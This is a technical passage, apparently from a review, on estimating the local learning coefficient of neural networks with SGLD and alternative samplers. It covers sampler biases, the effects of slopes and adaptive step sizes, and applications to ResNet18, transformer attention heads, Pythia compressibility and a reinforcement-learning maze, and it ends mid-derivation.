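Absolute values depend heavily on the settings, so most studies compare estimates made with the same settings. Cullen and colleagues call this vital. For ResNet18, Lau and colleagues did one calibration run for each set of experiments and used the chosen settings for every checkpoint and training configuration in the set. Tuning each checkpoint separately would make it impossible to tell whether a difference came from the networks or from the tuning.

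Fixed settings that suit one checkpoint may not suit another. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can produce negative estimates and divergent chains. They removed these cases by hand and report that there were too few to change the curves. Such failures are visible, but a chain that is too short at some checkpoints, or has steps that are somewhat too large, returns a plausible estimate, so the error is easy to miss.

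Wang and colleagues found that the largest Hessian eigenvalue of their language model reached about 5,000 at some point in training but was much smaller most of the time. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a curvature of 5,000 would require an ε below 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly forty times smaller than the 0.001 they used for the heads. Their chains may still have been stable, because a single head is exposed to only part of the model's curvature. They also computed the eigenvalues from just three samples, which may exaggerate the largest one.

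They faced the same dilemma when they tried to count the Hessian's large eigenvalues over training. With a fixed threshold of 500, the count hardly changed early in training, when the eigenvalues were small. A threshold of 7% of the largest eigenvalue adapted to each checkpoint, but the definition of "large" then kept changing, so they could not interpret the resulting curve. They regard both results as inconclusive.

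Fixed settings can also create a spurious trend without any numerical errors. Suppose a network has 1,000 curved directions whose curvature rises from 0.1 early in training to 10 later, and all other directions are exactly flat. The local learning coefficient is 500 at both times, but with γ/(nβ) = 1, the estimate rises from 45 to 455. Anyone using those settings would see the same tenfold increase, even with a perfect sampler.

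A reasonable compromise is to fix nβ and γ throughout a comparison and let ε, the batch size and the chain length vary, provided that each run reaches its plateau. If the chains are too short for that, as in most of the experiments on large networks, the product of ε and the number of steps also has to stay fixed, because it determines which curvatures count towards the estimate. Lau and colleagues did not keep this product fixed across the sizes of their deep linear networks. From the class with 100,000 weights to the largest, they reduced ε fivefold but kept the chains at 50,000 steps, so the curvature at which a direction counts half rose from 0.002 to 0.010.

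There is no established, principled rule for choosing β and γ. A free-energy argument supports β = 1/log n, but no similar argument supports nβ = 30, and for γ there is only a conjecture that suitable penalties exist. Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their LLC estimates are accurate, but have reason to believe that the order of the estimates is correct. But the order can also depend on the penalty, so a comparison is safer if the user repeats it at several values of γ/(nβ), perhaps ten times lower and ten times higher, and reports any pair of networks whose order changes.

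## Other samplers for the same average

The formula for λ̂ needs the average loss under the penalized posterior, and any sampler that draws from that distribution can supply it. The alternatives to SGLD reuse most of its update. Write f for the term in brackets there, γ(w* − w) − nβg, so that SGLD is

w ← w + (ε/2) f + η

where η again has variance ε in each parameter.

### Rejecting bad steps

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) proposes the same step as SGLD but with the gradient on all n samples, and accepts it with the probability given earlier as a diagnostic for SGLD. After a rejection, the chain stays where it is and the old loss is recorded again. This accept-or-reject step removes the step-size error and prevents runaway chains.

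The drawback is that every step requires a gradient and a loss computed on the full dataset. Minibatches can't easily replace the full dataset, because the acceptance rule depends on nβ times the change in average loss, and this product must be accurate to within about 1. With nβ = 72,000 and batches of 500, a minibatch estimate is that accurate only if the change in loss varies between samples by less than about 0.0003. Large networks also need small steps. With d equally steep directions, the step size ε has to shrink as d^(−1/3) to keep the same acceptance rate, so a million directions need a step size a hundred times smaller than one direction.

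In Furman and Lau's comparison on a small ReLU network, described earlier, MALA and SGLD gave estimates that agreed at every dataset size from 100 to 100,000, and SGLD's speed advantage grew with dataset size.

The agreement is weaker evidence about step-size errors than it appears, because MALA may have had little error to correct on most of these datasets. The step size of 10⁻⁵ inflates a direction's contribution by more than 10% only if the direction's curvature exceeds about 1,700 at n = 100, or about 4 at n = 100,000.

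Full gradients can require less computation on small datasets. *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues, 2026) compares SGLD with the same method run on full gradients, without the rejection step, at equal accuracy. When batches are much smaller than the dataset, the full-gradient method needs less computation only up to a dataset size of roughly one over the permitted root-mean-square error. For an error of 0.01, that is about a hundred data points, ignoring constant factors, and nearly every network people study is trained on far more.

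### A step size for each parameter

RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD keeps a running average v_i of the squared minibatch gradient for each parameter i, and gives the parameter its own step size:

v_i ← ρv_i + (1 − ρ)g_i²

ε_i = ε / (√v_i + c)

w_i ← w_i + (ε_i/2) f_i + noise of variance ε_i

The decay rate ρ is slightly below 1, and c is a small positive constant. The sampler stores one extra number per parameter and takes almost no more time than SGLD.

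Preconditioning corrects for unequal curvature. Near a quadratic minimum v_i is proportional to κ_i, so the step size is proportional to 1/√κ_i, and shallow directions get longer steps. In the earlier example with curvatures from 10 to 10⁻⁴, SGLD at its stability limit needed at least 22,000 steps for the shallowest direction to relax. With preconditioning, about 70 are enough if the curved directions line up with individual weights. If they run diagonally across many weights, separate step sizes help much less.

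Preconditioning also limits how far the loss gradient can move a weight in one step. Since v_i is at least (1 − ρ)g_i², this distance is at most εnβ/(2√(1 − ρ)), however steep the gradient. The pull towards w* can still become unstable for weights with no gradient, such as those leading out of a ReLU unit that never activates. For these weights, v_i decays to zero and the step size grows to ε/c, so stability requires c to exceed εγ/4.

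The Adam-like variant replaces g in the drift with a running average of recent gradients, which requires storing a second number per parameter. The averaging spreads each minibatch gradient error over many steps but doesn't reduce its total contribution. It also makes the drift lag behind the position. On a quadratic loss with full gradients and the usual decay rate of 0.9, this lag makes the step-size error 19 times as large for small steps. However, the chain stays stable up to ε_i a = 76 instead of 4, where a = nβκ + γ as before. At ε_i a = 4, where the version without averaging diverges, the Adam-like chain returns 21 times the correct contribution.

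### Momentum and a thermostat

Stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives the weights a momentum p, which friction α gradually removes:

p ← (1 − α)p + (ε/2) f + √α η

w ← w + p

With α = 1 the momentum disappears and the update is SGLD. With a small α, each push keeps moving the weights for about 1/α steps, so a weight with no force on it spreads as fast as it would under SGLD with step size ε/α. This helps when chains are too short. For α = 0.1, the largest stable value of ε/α is 19 times SGLD's largest stable step size. Minibatch noise still inflates the estimate by as much as it would under SGLD with step size ε/α. The method also stores one extra number per parameter.

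The stochastic-gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) adjusts the friction to compensate for minibatch noise of unknown size. It keeps the injected noise at its initial strength, √α₀ η, and adds the update

α ← α + ‖p‖²/d − ε/2

Minibatch noise makes p too large on average, so the friction rises until the mean square of p is back to ε/2. The extra friction cancels the effect of this noise to first order if all directions have equal gradient noise, but in a network they don't. The thermostat averages over all d parameters, so if only one direction in a hundred has gradient noise, the friction rises by only a hundredth of the amount required to cancel the noise in that direction.

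Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode for these two samplers has different constants. Their SGHMC noise has variance 2αε, so setting α = 1 gives SGLD with twice the correct noise variance. On a quadratic loss, a settled chain would return about twice the right answer. Their thermostat pseudocode uses the norm of p without squaring it and scales the noise with the changing friction. These may be misprints, since both samplers gave accurate estimates in the benchmark. If the experiments did use the printed SGHMC noise variance, the accurate SGHMC estimates came from chains that had not settled.

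### Five samplers on deep linear networks

Hitchcock and Hoogland ran SGLD and these four alternatives on the deep linear network benchmark described earlier.

In the class with 10 million weights, every sampler had a mean error near zero at some step size when tested at special parameters, the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp and Adam variants stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes. Among settings where fewer than 10% of runs failed, they also had the best combinations of low mean error and low spread. The same was true at 1 million and 100 million weights, though their advantage was smaller at 100 million. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 weights.

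The two adaptive samplers also ordered pairs of estimates better than SGLD in the larger networks. They reached good ordering at smaller step sizes than they needed for good accuracy. A plausible explanation is that the chains had not settled at those smaller step sizes, so the estimates may all have been too low by similar proportions and still been in the right order.

The samplers ranked differently in small networks of up to about 10,000 weights, the only class with generic, less degenerate starting points. In these networks, the best step size was the same at generic and special points for every sampler except SGHMC. All five samplers gave more scattered estimates at special points.

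| Sampler | Main correction | Special points, 1 to 100 million weights | Small networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | none | accurate mainly at step sizes where some runs fail | accurate at generic points, low at special ones |
| RMSProp variant | unequal curvature | among the two best | low spread, but too high at generic points |
| Adam variant | unequal curvature | among the two best | low spread, but too high at generic points |
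| SGHMC | slow spreading | fewer usable step sizes than the adaptive samplers | among the two best overall |
| SGNHT | slow spreading and gradient noise | fewer usable step sizes than the adaptive samplers | among the two best overall |

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates at generic points. They also can't tell whether the adaptive samplers would outperform the others at generic points in large networks, which the benchmark doesn't cover. This matters when choosing a sampler, because nobody knows which kind of point a trained network resembles more. They suggest a sampler that combines momentum with preconditioning, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

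The two adaptive samplers fail differently as the step size grows. Above a certain step size, the RMSProp variant's loss trace has large spikes and its estimates exceed d/2, the theoretical maximum, by orders of magnitude. The Adam variant gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign of trouble in its loss traces. This may be because gradient averaging leaves a wide range of step sizes where the chain is stable but badly biased (see the lag calculation above). Hitchcock and Hoogland count RMSProp's sudden failure as an advantage, because a user who doesn't know the true answer can see that the step size is wrong.

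That argument is sound for steps that are too long, because they fail visibly, but it doesn't cover steps that are too short or an error that persists at every step size.

### A test on an attention head

To see whether the advantage carries over to a language model, Hitchcock and Hoogland trained a small attention-only transformer with four layers and eight heads per layer. It had a hidden dimension of 256 and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and they trained it for 75,000 steps on a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection. They estimated the coefficient of single heads at checkpoints throughout training, letting the sampler move only that head's weights. They ran SGLD and the RMSProp variant at four step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. Each curve of the estimates over training took about 15 minutes to compute on one TPUv4, a Google AI chip.

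No exact value exists for such a head, so the samplers were judged by how stable their estimates were. On the one head with reported results, the second in the third layer, the RMSProp variant gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp variant returned NaN, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate curve.

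The comparison is slightly uneven because the same ε gives the two samplers different step sizes. The RMSProp variant divides ε by the size of the gradient, so a weight with a typical gradient of 0.01 has an actual step size of a hundred times ε. Four values of ε that span a factor of 30 may cover a good range for one sampler and a poor one for the other. Stable estimates may also be inaccurate. The result is still a practical reason to prefer the RMSProp variant to SGLD for attention heads, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses this variant for policy networks.

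### Adaptive scaling changes the distribution

A step size that depends on the current position changes how long the chain spends in each region. If the step size ε is twice as large in one region, the chain takes about half as many draws there. To correct for this, the drift needs an extra term. When each weight has its own step size ε_i, that term is half the derivative of ε_i with respect to that weight. Since ε_i depends on the gradient, computing the term requires second derivatives of the loss. The RMSProp variant in the benchmark omits it, as most users do.

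Its inventors argued that the correction term is negligible because the running average depends only weakly on the latest gradient. Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2025), in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, showed that the term is not negligible, even with full gradients and vanishing steps. As ε shrinks, the weights barely move in the time the average takes to refresh, so the average follows the current gradient. In one dimension, a sampler without the correction then draws from the target density divided by the local step size.

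To check the formula, Rensmeyer and Niggemann ran several adaptive samplers on a standard normal distribution for ten million steps each, and the results matched their predictions. The RMSProp variant drew far too few samples near zero, where the normal density peaks, because the gradient vanishes there and the chain moves quickly through the region. The original Adam-based sampler drew too many samples around the peak. That sampler adds a preconditioned term to the drift but leaves the noise unscaled. The benchmark's version scales the noise, and its bias should resemble that of the RMSProp variant.

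For the learning coefficient, the consequences in this limit are severe. Take the loss w^(2k) in one dimension, with a negligible penalty and constant c. The step size is proportional to 1/|w|^(2k−1), so the sampled density gains a factor of |w|^(2k−1), and nβ times the average loss becomes

(1 + 2k − 1)/(2k) = 1

for every k. The correct values are 1/2 for w², 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/8 for w⁸. A sampler in this limit would therefore double the first coefficient, multiply the last by eight, and lose the order of all three.

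Real runs can be far from the limit for two reasons. First, the running average covers about 100 steps when ρ = 0.99, so a direction that relaxes in far fewer steps has a nearly constant v_i and almost no bias. Second, minibatch noise also contributes to v_i. If the model can reproduce the truth, this noise adds κ/b, where b is the batch size, while the part of v_i that depends on w averages κ/(nβ). With nβ = 72,000 and batches of 500, the noise dominates and the bias on a quadratic direction is under 1%. With nβ = 30 and the same batches, the bias can approach 90%. The estimator is therefore more prone to this bias at the low values of nβ common in work on language models.

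Minibatch noise biases the estimate upward, which could explain the overestimates at generic points. Whether the bias is large enough depends on how noisy the labels are, since without label noise the minibatch noise vanishes at w*. Finite step sizes also bias the estimate upward, so the benchmark can't distinguish between the two causes.

An estimator can be useful even if its draws come from the wrong distribution, because λ̂ depends on the draws only through their average loss. The benchmark measures that average directly, and the theory doesn't invalidate the measurement. But errors can also cancel to produce a good score, as in the earlier example with two curved directions. The measured accuracy is therefore good evidence that the estimator works for deep linear networks at similar settings, and weaker evidence that it works elsewhere.

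Rensmeyer and Niggemann show that dividing the correction term by 1 − ρ restores the right distribution for the RMSProp variant in the limit of small steps. Computing the term roughly doubles the time and memory per step. Letting v_i adapt during burn-in and then freezing it takes less time and memory, because a constant scale needs no correction. For the same reason, the scales that Furman and Lau set by hand did no harm. Frozen scales can become a poor fit at a degenerate minimum, where curvature grows as the chain moves away. Still, comparing a frozen run with an uncorrected adaptive one would show whether the bias matters.

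Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, propose a sampler that adjusts a single step size shared by all the weights. It shortens the step when recent gradients are large, within fixed limits, and weights each draw by its step size in the final average. The weighting corrects for the shorter time the sampler spends in regions with long steps, so the method needs no second derivatives. On handwritten digits, it did slightly better than SGLD when the prior created sharp curvature and no better when the prior was Gaussian. The paper does not use it to estimate learning coefficients. A single step size also can't help when steep and shallow directions exist at the same point, which is the main difficulty in most networks.

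### Two updates without a test on the coefficient

Tamed samplers attack the runaway problem directly by shrinking the drift when it is large:

w ← w + (ε/2) f / (1 + (ε/2)‖f‖) + η

The drift is never longer than 1, and for small ε the update is nearly the same as SGLD's. In the earlier example with the loss w⁴, a chain at 1.1R, just beyond the radius where overshooting starts, jumped to −1.56R and then diverged. With nβ = 72,000 and ε = 10⁻³, the tamed chain moves from the same point to −0.93R, back in the stable region.

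In a large network, taming by the total length of f distorts the estimate, because f is long even when the sampler is not diverging. With a million directions of curvature 0.01, batches of 500 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this taming would weaken the drift enough to raise the estimate by about 16%. Minibatch noise alone would raise it by under 3%. Taming each coordinate separately avoids most of this error. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite several tamed methods as possible ways to prevent divergence but did not include any in the benchmark.

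The stochastic-gradient Leimkuhler–Matthews integrator of Ye and colleagues changes only the noise. It replaces η with the average of the current and previous noise vectors, so each vector serves twice:

w ← w + (ε/2) f + (η_previous + η)/2

Each step still needs one minibatch gradient. To first order in ε, reusing the noise removes the bias from the step size and leaves only the bias from gradient noise. On a quadratic loss with full gradients, the spread of the samples is exactly right at every stable step size.

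How much the new integrator would improve an estimate of the coefficient depends on nβ. With nβ = 72,000, batches of 500, κ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, minibatch noise causes nearly all of the error, and the inflation factor falls only from 3.66 to 3.64. With nβ = 30, κ = 30 and ε = 0.001, the error falls from 31% to 2%. These figures ignore the penalty and assume that the model can reproduce the truth. The new integrator diverges at the same step size as SGLD and relaxes no faster in shallow directions.

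Ye and colleagues tested this sampler on a Gaussian mixture, ring-shaped distributions and a logistic regression on handwritten digits, and its estimated error was smaller than SGLD's. They did not test it on the learning coefficient, but doing so would be easy, since it only requires changing one line of an existing SGLD program and storing one vector.

They also discuss extrapolation in the step size, which can reduce the error from minibatch noise too. This involves running the sampler at step sizes ε and ε/2, doubling the second estimate and subtracting the first. In the example with nβ = 72,000, it lowers the inflation factor from about 3.6 to 0.98 for both SGLD and the new integrator. Both runs have to settle first, and the combined estimate has about twice the random error of a single run.

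## Estimates in trained networks with no known answer

In a real network, w* comes from training and is usually one of a series of saved checkpoints. The theory requires w* to be a local minimum of the population loss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to check this, and that they mostly compute estimates in the middle of training, when w* is unlikely to be a minimum.

### What the formula returns on a slope

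Suppose that the loss near w* is exactly linear, L_n(w) = L_n(w*) + g·x, where x = w − w* and g is the gradient. The penalized density is then proportional to

exp(−nβ g·x − (γ/2)‖x‖²).

Completing the square turns the exponent into −(γ/2)‖x + nβg/γ‖² plus a constant. So x is Gaussian, with mean −nβg/γ and variance 1/γ in every direction. The average of g·x is −nβ‖g‖²/γ, and multiplying by nβ gives

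λ̂ = −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

With nβ = 30, γ = 200 and ‖g‖ = 1, the estimate is −4.5, although a true coefficient can't be negative. This is the exact average, so a better sampler would give the same number. The estimate is negative because the samples move downhill until the penalty balances the slope. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* gives this derivation and also shows that the slope raises a variance-based estimate by the same amount.

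Most checkpoints have both slope and curvature. On a quadratic loss, a direction with slope g_i and curvature κ_i contributes

nβκ_i/(2a_i) − (nβ)² g_i² (nβκ_i + 2γ)/(2a_i²), where a_i = nβκ_i + γ.

The first term is the soft count of curved directions described earlier, and the second is the effect of the slope. If no curvature is negative, the slope can only lower the estimate, and by at most nβ times the height of w* above the lowest point of the quadratic. For a classifier with a training loss of 0.001, the slope therefore lowers the estimate by at most 4.6 at nβ = 4,600, since the loss can't fall below zero. For a language model with a loss of 3, the same reasoning gives a limit of 13,800 at that nβ, which is too large to be useful.

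Saddle points also lower the estimate, even though the gradient there is zero. At nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a direction with curvature 5 contributes 0.21 to the estimate, while one with curvature −5 contributes −1.5. If the curvature is below −6.7, the penalty no longer confines the samples, and they move downhill until the loss stops being quadratic.

A positive estimate can contain the same error as a negative one, but its sign doesn't reveal the problem. For example, an estimate of 20 may be a soft count of 24.5 minus 4.5. If the gradient norm falls from 2 to 0 during training, the amount subtracted at these settings shrinks from 18 to 0. The estimate then rises by 18 even though no curvature has changed, which looks like growing complexity.

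The earlier sweep that multiplies nβ and γ by the same factor also measures the slope's effect. On a quadratic loss it leaves the soft count unchanged, but the slope term grows in proportion to the factor. If doubling both settings lowers the estimate from 20 to 15.5, the slope term was 4.5 and the soft count is 24.5. (Minibatch noise pushes the other way, so the batches have to be large.)

### An exponent and a reading at one scale

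The volume law gives an exponent of 1 at any checkpoint w* where the loss gradient g is nonzero, whatever the network has learned. The parameters near w* with |L(w) − L(w*)| < δ form a slab of thickness 2δ/‖g‖, so their volume is proportional to δ.

What an estimate reveals about such a checkpoint therefore depends on the particular nβ and γ. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance* calls the result a finite-scale response rather than an estimate of the coefficient. It describes how the average loss changes when the weights move by amounts these settings allow.

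### Learning rate, batch size and momentum in ResNet18

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 images and varied one training setting at a time.

| Varied | Values | Held fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | batches of 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batches of 512 | 20,000 |

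Lau and colleagues repeated every run with five random seeds and kept the sampler's settings fixed within each set of runs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were all associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The patterns for learning rate and batch size also held when they trained with momentum 0.9. They conclude that these choices push training towards simpler networks, a difference that the training loss can't show because it reaches zero in most runs.

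The pattern is consistent and unlikely to be noise. It is harder to say whether the pattern reflects the local learning coefficient, because the experiments include no comparison with curvature, weight norm or gradient size.

The effect of gradient size is the easiest to assess. Larger steps and noisier gradients keep SGD higher above the minimum, which would lower the estimate in all three sets. But this can matter only while the training loss is well above zero, so it may distort the early part of the curves but should hardly affect the end.

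Curvature is a more serious alternative explanation. When a classifier is confident and correct, its loss on an image and the curvature of that loss with respect to its outputs are both about equal to the probability it gives to the wrong answers. A run with a loss of 0.0001 therefore has about a hundredth of the output curvature of a run with a loss of 0.01, though both losses look like zero on a plot. In these experiments, a direction with a curvature of about 0.26 counts as half a direction, so a run can lose directions from the count just by becoming more confident.

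The weight norm could have the same effect. The standard ResNet18 normalizes the output of each convolution, so scaling up the convolution's weights lowers the curvature without changing the predictions. The gradient in such layers is perpendicular to the weights, so each step of plain SGD increases their norm, and larger or noisier steps increase it more. Estimates should therefore be lower at high learning rates and small batch sizes, even if the learned functions are equally complex.

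Another set of runs suggests that the weight norm is not the whole explanation. Lau and colleagues added a penalty α‖w‖² to the training loss, with α from 0 to 0.1. A stronger penalty should reduce the weight norm and raise the estimate, but the estimates fell. The slope of the loss may be partly responsible. The sampler uses the loss without the penalty, which has gradient −2αw at a minimum of the penalized loss. If α = 0.01 and the layers without normalization have a weight norm of 10, the gradient norm is 0.2, which would lower the estimate by about 40 over a chain as long as theirs.

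The batch-size runs also differ in how much data they process. In 100,000 steps, a run with batches of 16 makes 32 passes over the training images, and a run with batches of 1,024 makes 2,048. Comparing the runs at equal loss or after equal numbers of passes would help separate the effect of batch size from that of the amount of training.

### Estimates for some of the weights or for other data

Wang and colleagues defined two restricted versions of the coefficient. The *weight-refined* coefficient applies the volume law to a chosen group of weights, such as one attention head, with the rest frozen at their trained values, so the estimation program updates only the chosen weights. The *data-refined* coefficient keeps the trained network but replaces the training distribution with another, such as computer code, so both the gradients and the recorded losses come from the new data. The two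 restrictions can be combined.

Researchers estimated the local learning coefficient of each of the sixteen attention heads in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, trained on a subset of the Pile. They sorted the heads into types by behaviour. Some heads attend to the previous or the current token, and two are induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They called the rest multigram heads, because removing them mainly harms the prediction of common token sequences. They then used a standard algorithm, without giving it these labels, to cluster the heads by how their estimates changed over training. The clusters matched the types. In the second layer, heads with higher final estimates tended to have memorized more multigrams.

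This is good evidence that the estimates carry information about what heads do, since the classification came from attention patterns and from removing heads. It is weaker evidence about the coefficient itself, because the estimates may mostly reflect the Hessian trace at the settings used. Wang and colleagues tested the trace and found that it detected some of the same developmental stages and separated the clusters of heads. The trace rose and fell with the estimates early and late in training, but less reliably in the middle stages. Wang and colleagues consider the estimates easier to interpret and better founded in theory than the trace, but curvature alone seems to account for much of the separation between heads.

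The data-refined estimates were a sharper test because Wang and colleagues stated predictions for them. They expected induction heads to have higher estimates on code than on the training data, because code repeats its own syntax and variable names, and they expected heads specialized in multigrams that are rare in code to have lower ones. The results matched both predictions. The two induction heads had nearly equal estimates on the training data but clearly different ones on code. The texts on which removing the head with the higher estimate did the most damage contained more punctuation and special characters than those for the other head.

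The definition requires w* to be a minimum of the loss on the new data, at least in the weights allowed to move, but training doesn't ensure this. If the loss slopes at w*, the estimate is lower, which could explain part of the drop in the multigram heads. A slope can't easily explain the rise in the induction heads, so the rise is the stronger result. Computing the norm of the loss gradient on code for each head's weights would show how much the slope matters.

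The settings also influenced the shape of the curves. In an earlier study of the same transformers, the estimate for the whole network decreased from step 6,500 to step 8,500. On several other datasets this decrease flattened out, and on others it shifted to between steps 5,500 and 8,000. Wang and colleagues attribute these changes more to raising nβ from 23 to 30 than to the data. If so, a 30% change in one setting can move or remove a feature researchers use to mark a stage of development.

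### Compressibility in language models

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates with how far a network can be compressed before its loss rises by a fixed amount, which can be measured without sampling. They tested Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. Their compression methods included quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorization, which replaces large matrices with products of smaller ones.

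Models with larger estimates tended to be less compressible. For quantization, the estimate was linearly related to compressibility in bits over a large fraction of training. Urdshals and colleagues claim a close correlation for compression in general, and they regard the result as an independent check on estimates in large transformers, for which no exact coefficient exists.

They also prove a theorem that gives a reason to expect this relation. Suppose a sender transmits a dataset by first naming a distribution that the model can represent and then encoding the data with it. The code gives short names to distributions that occupy a large volume of parameter space. The message is then longer than an encoding under the true distribution by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, as in the free energy, plus a bounded term. The proof assumes independent samples and a model that can represent the true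 distribution, and it specifies the named distribution to within a tolerance proportional to 1/n, where n is the sample size. Quantizing a language model involves a fixed tolerance and text that meets neither assumption, so the theorem does not predict the line on the plot.

The check is only partly independent of the estimate, because both depend on how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Rounding each weight to a grid of spacing Δ gives it an error with variance of about Δ²/12, which raises a quadratic loss by about Δ²Tr(H)/24 if the errors are independent. The coarsest acceptable grid therefore depends on the Hessian trace, and so does the estimate when the penalty is strong. The two would then be correlated even if no minimum were degenerate in the theory's sense.

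The two explanations predict different curves. If only the trace mattered, quadrupling the estimate would require one more bit per weight, so the number of bits would grow with the logarithm of the estimate. In the theory, the description length at a given tolerance is proportional to λ. A straight line would favour the theory only if it held over a wide range of estimates, because a logarithm also looks straight over a narrow range.

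Even on the sceptical reading, the result suggests that the estimates in models of this size reflect a real property of the network, since a badly unstable chain would be unlikely to produce estimates that track compressibility across checkpoints.

### Regret in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning there are no correct outputs to predict, so *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable average reward and the current one. The researchers train a convolutional network to guide a mouse to cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese is in a uniformly random cell in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they can compute the regret exactly.

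Training passed through three phases. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and collected cheese on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, with the same sampler settings used for all of them, the mean estimates rose from phase to phase while regret fell.

| Phase | Mean estimate | Standard deviation | Estimate divided by nβ |
|---|---|---|---|
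| Up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 | 0.03 |
| Towards the corner | 126.2 | 47.0 | 0.13 |
| Straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 | 0.33 |

This study tests simpler explanations more thoroughly than the others discussed here. The weight norm rose steadily from about 70 to 77, without the jumps seen in the estimates. It kept rising late in the third phase, when the estimates gradually fell although the policy hardly changed. The researchers also tested whether the estimate is a linear function of regret, using 23 runs that showed all three phases, and rejected this with p = 0.0001. A nonlinear relation could also produce that result, but the late fall in the estimates at nearly constant regret is evidence against any fixed relation. Neither check rules out curvature as an explanation.

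The last column of the table shows how far the sampler moved from the trained policy. The settings were nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200, so an estimate of 328.7 means that regret rose by 0.33 on average. Since the reward for an episode is at most 1, the sampled policies in the third phase were much worse than the trained policy, and the estimate describes a broad region around the trained policy. Regret also has a maximum, so it has less room to rise in the early phases, when it is already high. That alone could make the estimate grow as regret falls.

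The slope matters more here than for the attention heads. On a linear regret, the formula gives −5,000‖g‖², so a gradient norm of 0.075 would subtract as much as the mean estimate for the first phase. The researchers knew of this risk and chose settings to avoid chains that spend much of their time at lower regret than the checkpoint, behavior they describe as the sampler training the model.

They also estimated the coefficient under different conditions from those used in training, which they argue makes sense because the minima stay in the same place. A policy that always takes a shortest path to the cheese is optimal however often the cheese is in the corner, provided that it can also appear elsewhere. In their test, they placed the cheese in the corner every time. The policies of the second and third phases then both have zero regret, and since regret can't be negative, the gradient is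 zero too. The estimate still often showed a spike or a sudden change of direction at the transition, even though the transition wasn't visible in the regret on these episodes, but the values varied far more within and between runs. The same argument doesn't apply to a language model evaluated on code, because weights that minimize the loss on mixed text may not minimize it on code.

### Comparing estimates with one another

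Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between models that share a context, varying one factor at a time. If the sampler multiplies every coefficient by the same number, the order and ratios are preserved, and if it subtracts the same amount from each, the differences are preserved. On deep linear networks, where the correct order is known, the better samplers mostly reproduced it.

The error depends on the geometry that the estimate is supposed to measure. Suppose one head has 1,000 directions of curvature 0.5 and another has 100 directions of curvature 50, with all other directions exactly flat. Their true coefficients are 500 and 50. A perfect sampler with nβ = 30 gives the following estimates.

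| γ | 1,000 directions, curvature 0.5 | 100 directions, curvature 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 35 | 44 |
| 20 | 214 | 49 |
| 2 | 441 | 50 |

At γ = 200 the order of the estimates is wrong, and repeating the runs with new seeds would give the same wrong order every time. Lowering γ reveals the problem in this example, but in a real network it may also let the chain drift away from the trained weights, so this check is not always possible.

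Shared settings cancel the error only if the networks also have similar curvatures and slopes. This is probably true of two seeds of the same training run at the same step, but often not of early and late checkpoints or of heads with different functions. The comparisons that researchers find most interesting are therefore among those where the error is least likely to cancel.

Many claims don't need the exponent at all, though.

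| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A training setting lowers the estimate | Readings at fixed settings, repeated over seeds |
| Two heads develop at different times | The same, and a check that the gradient is not responsible |
| One network tolerates coarser rounding | A reading at weight changes of about the same size as the rounding errors |
| One network has the lower learning coefficient | Two local minima, and an order that persists as γ/(nβ) decreases |
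| A network uses only a small fraction of its parameters | An accurate absolute value |
| A posterior switches to another solution at a certain n | An accurate difference between two exponents |

The finite-scale estimate may even be better than the exponent for predicting how well a network tolerates rounding, because the exponent describes tolerances far smaller than any that matter in practice.

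The estimates are least reliable as absolute values. Lau and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 3.4 million weights ten times and found that the estimates were stable across runs and only a tiny fraction of the number of weights. The stability is informative, but the small fraction is much less so, because at their settings a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to add even half of its full contribution to the estimate.

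The last claim in the table is central to the theory of learning in stages. If one solution has regret lower by ΔG but a coefficient higher by Δλ, the posterior switches to it at roughly the sample size n where n/log n = Δλ/ΔG. With ΔG = 0.05 and Δλ = 98, the estimated difference between the first two phases in the grid experiment, the switch comes at about 19,000 episodes. If the true Δλ is twice as large, it comes at about 42,000. An error that scales both coefficient estimates by the same factor doesn't cancel here, so estimates that put the phases in the right order could still give the wrong sample size for the switch.

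## Estimators that do not use the average loss

The accuracy of an estimate from the average loss depends on its baseline, the loss at w*. If training has fitted noise or stopped before reaching a minimum, the right baseline is unclear. Several other methods don't use the loss at w*. Some compute a different statistic from samples of the tempered posterior, and others replace sampling with curvature, algebra or a direct measurement of volume.

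### The variance of the loss

The derivation of the average-loss formula differentiated log Z(t) once, where t = nβ and Z(t) is the integral of exp(−tK) under the prior. Differentiating again gives the variance of the excess loss:

d²(log Z)/dt² = Var[K]

Since Z(t) ≈ C t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1) for large t, it follows that

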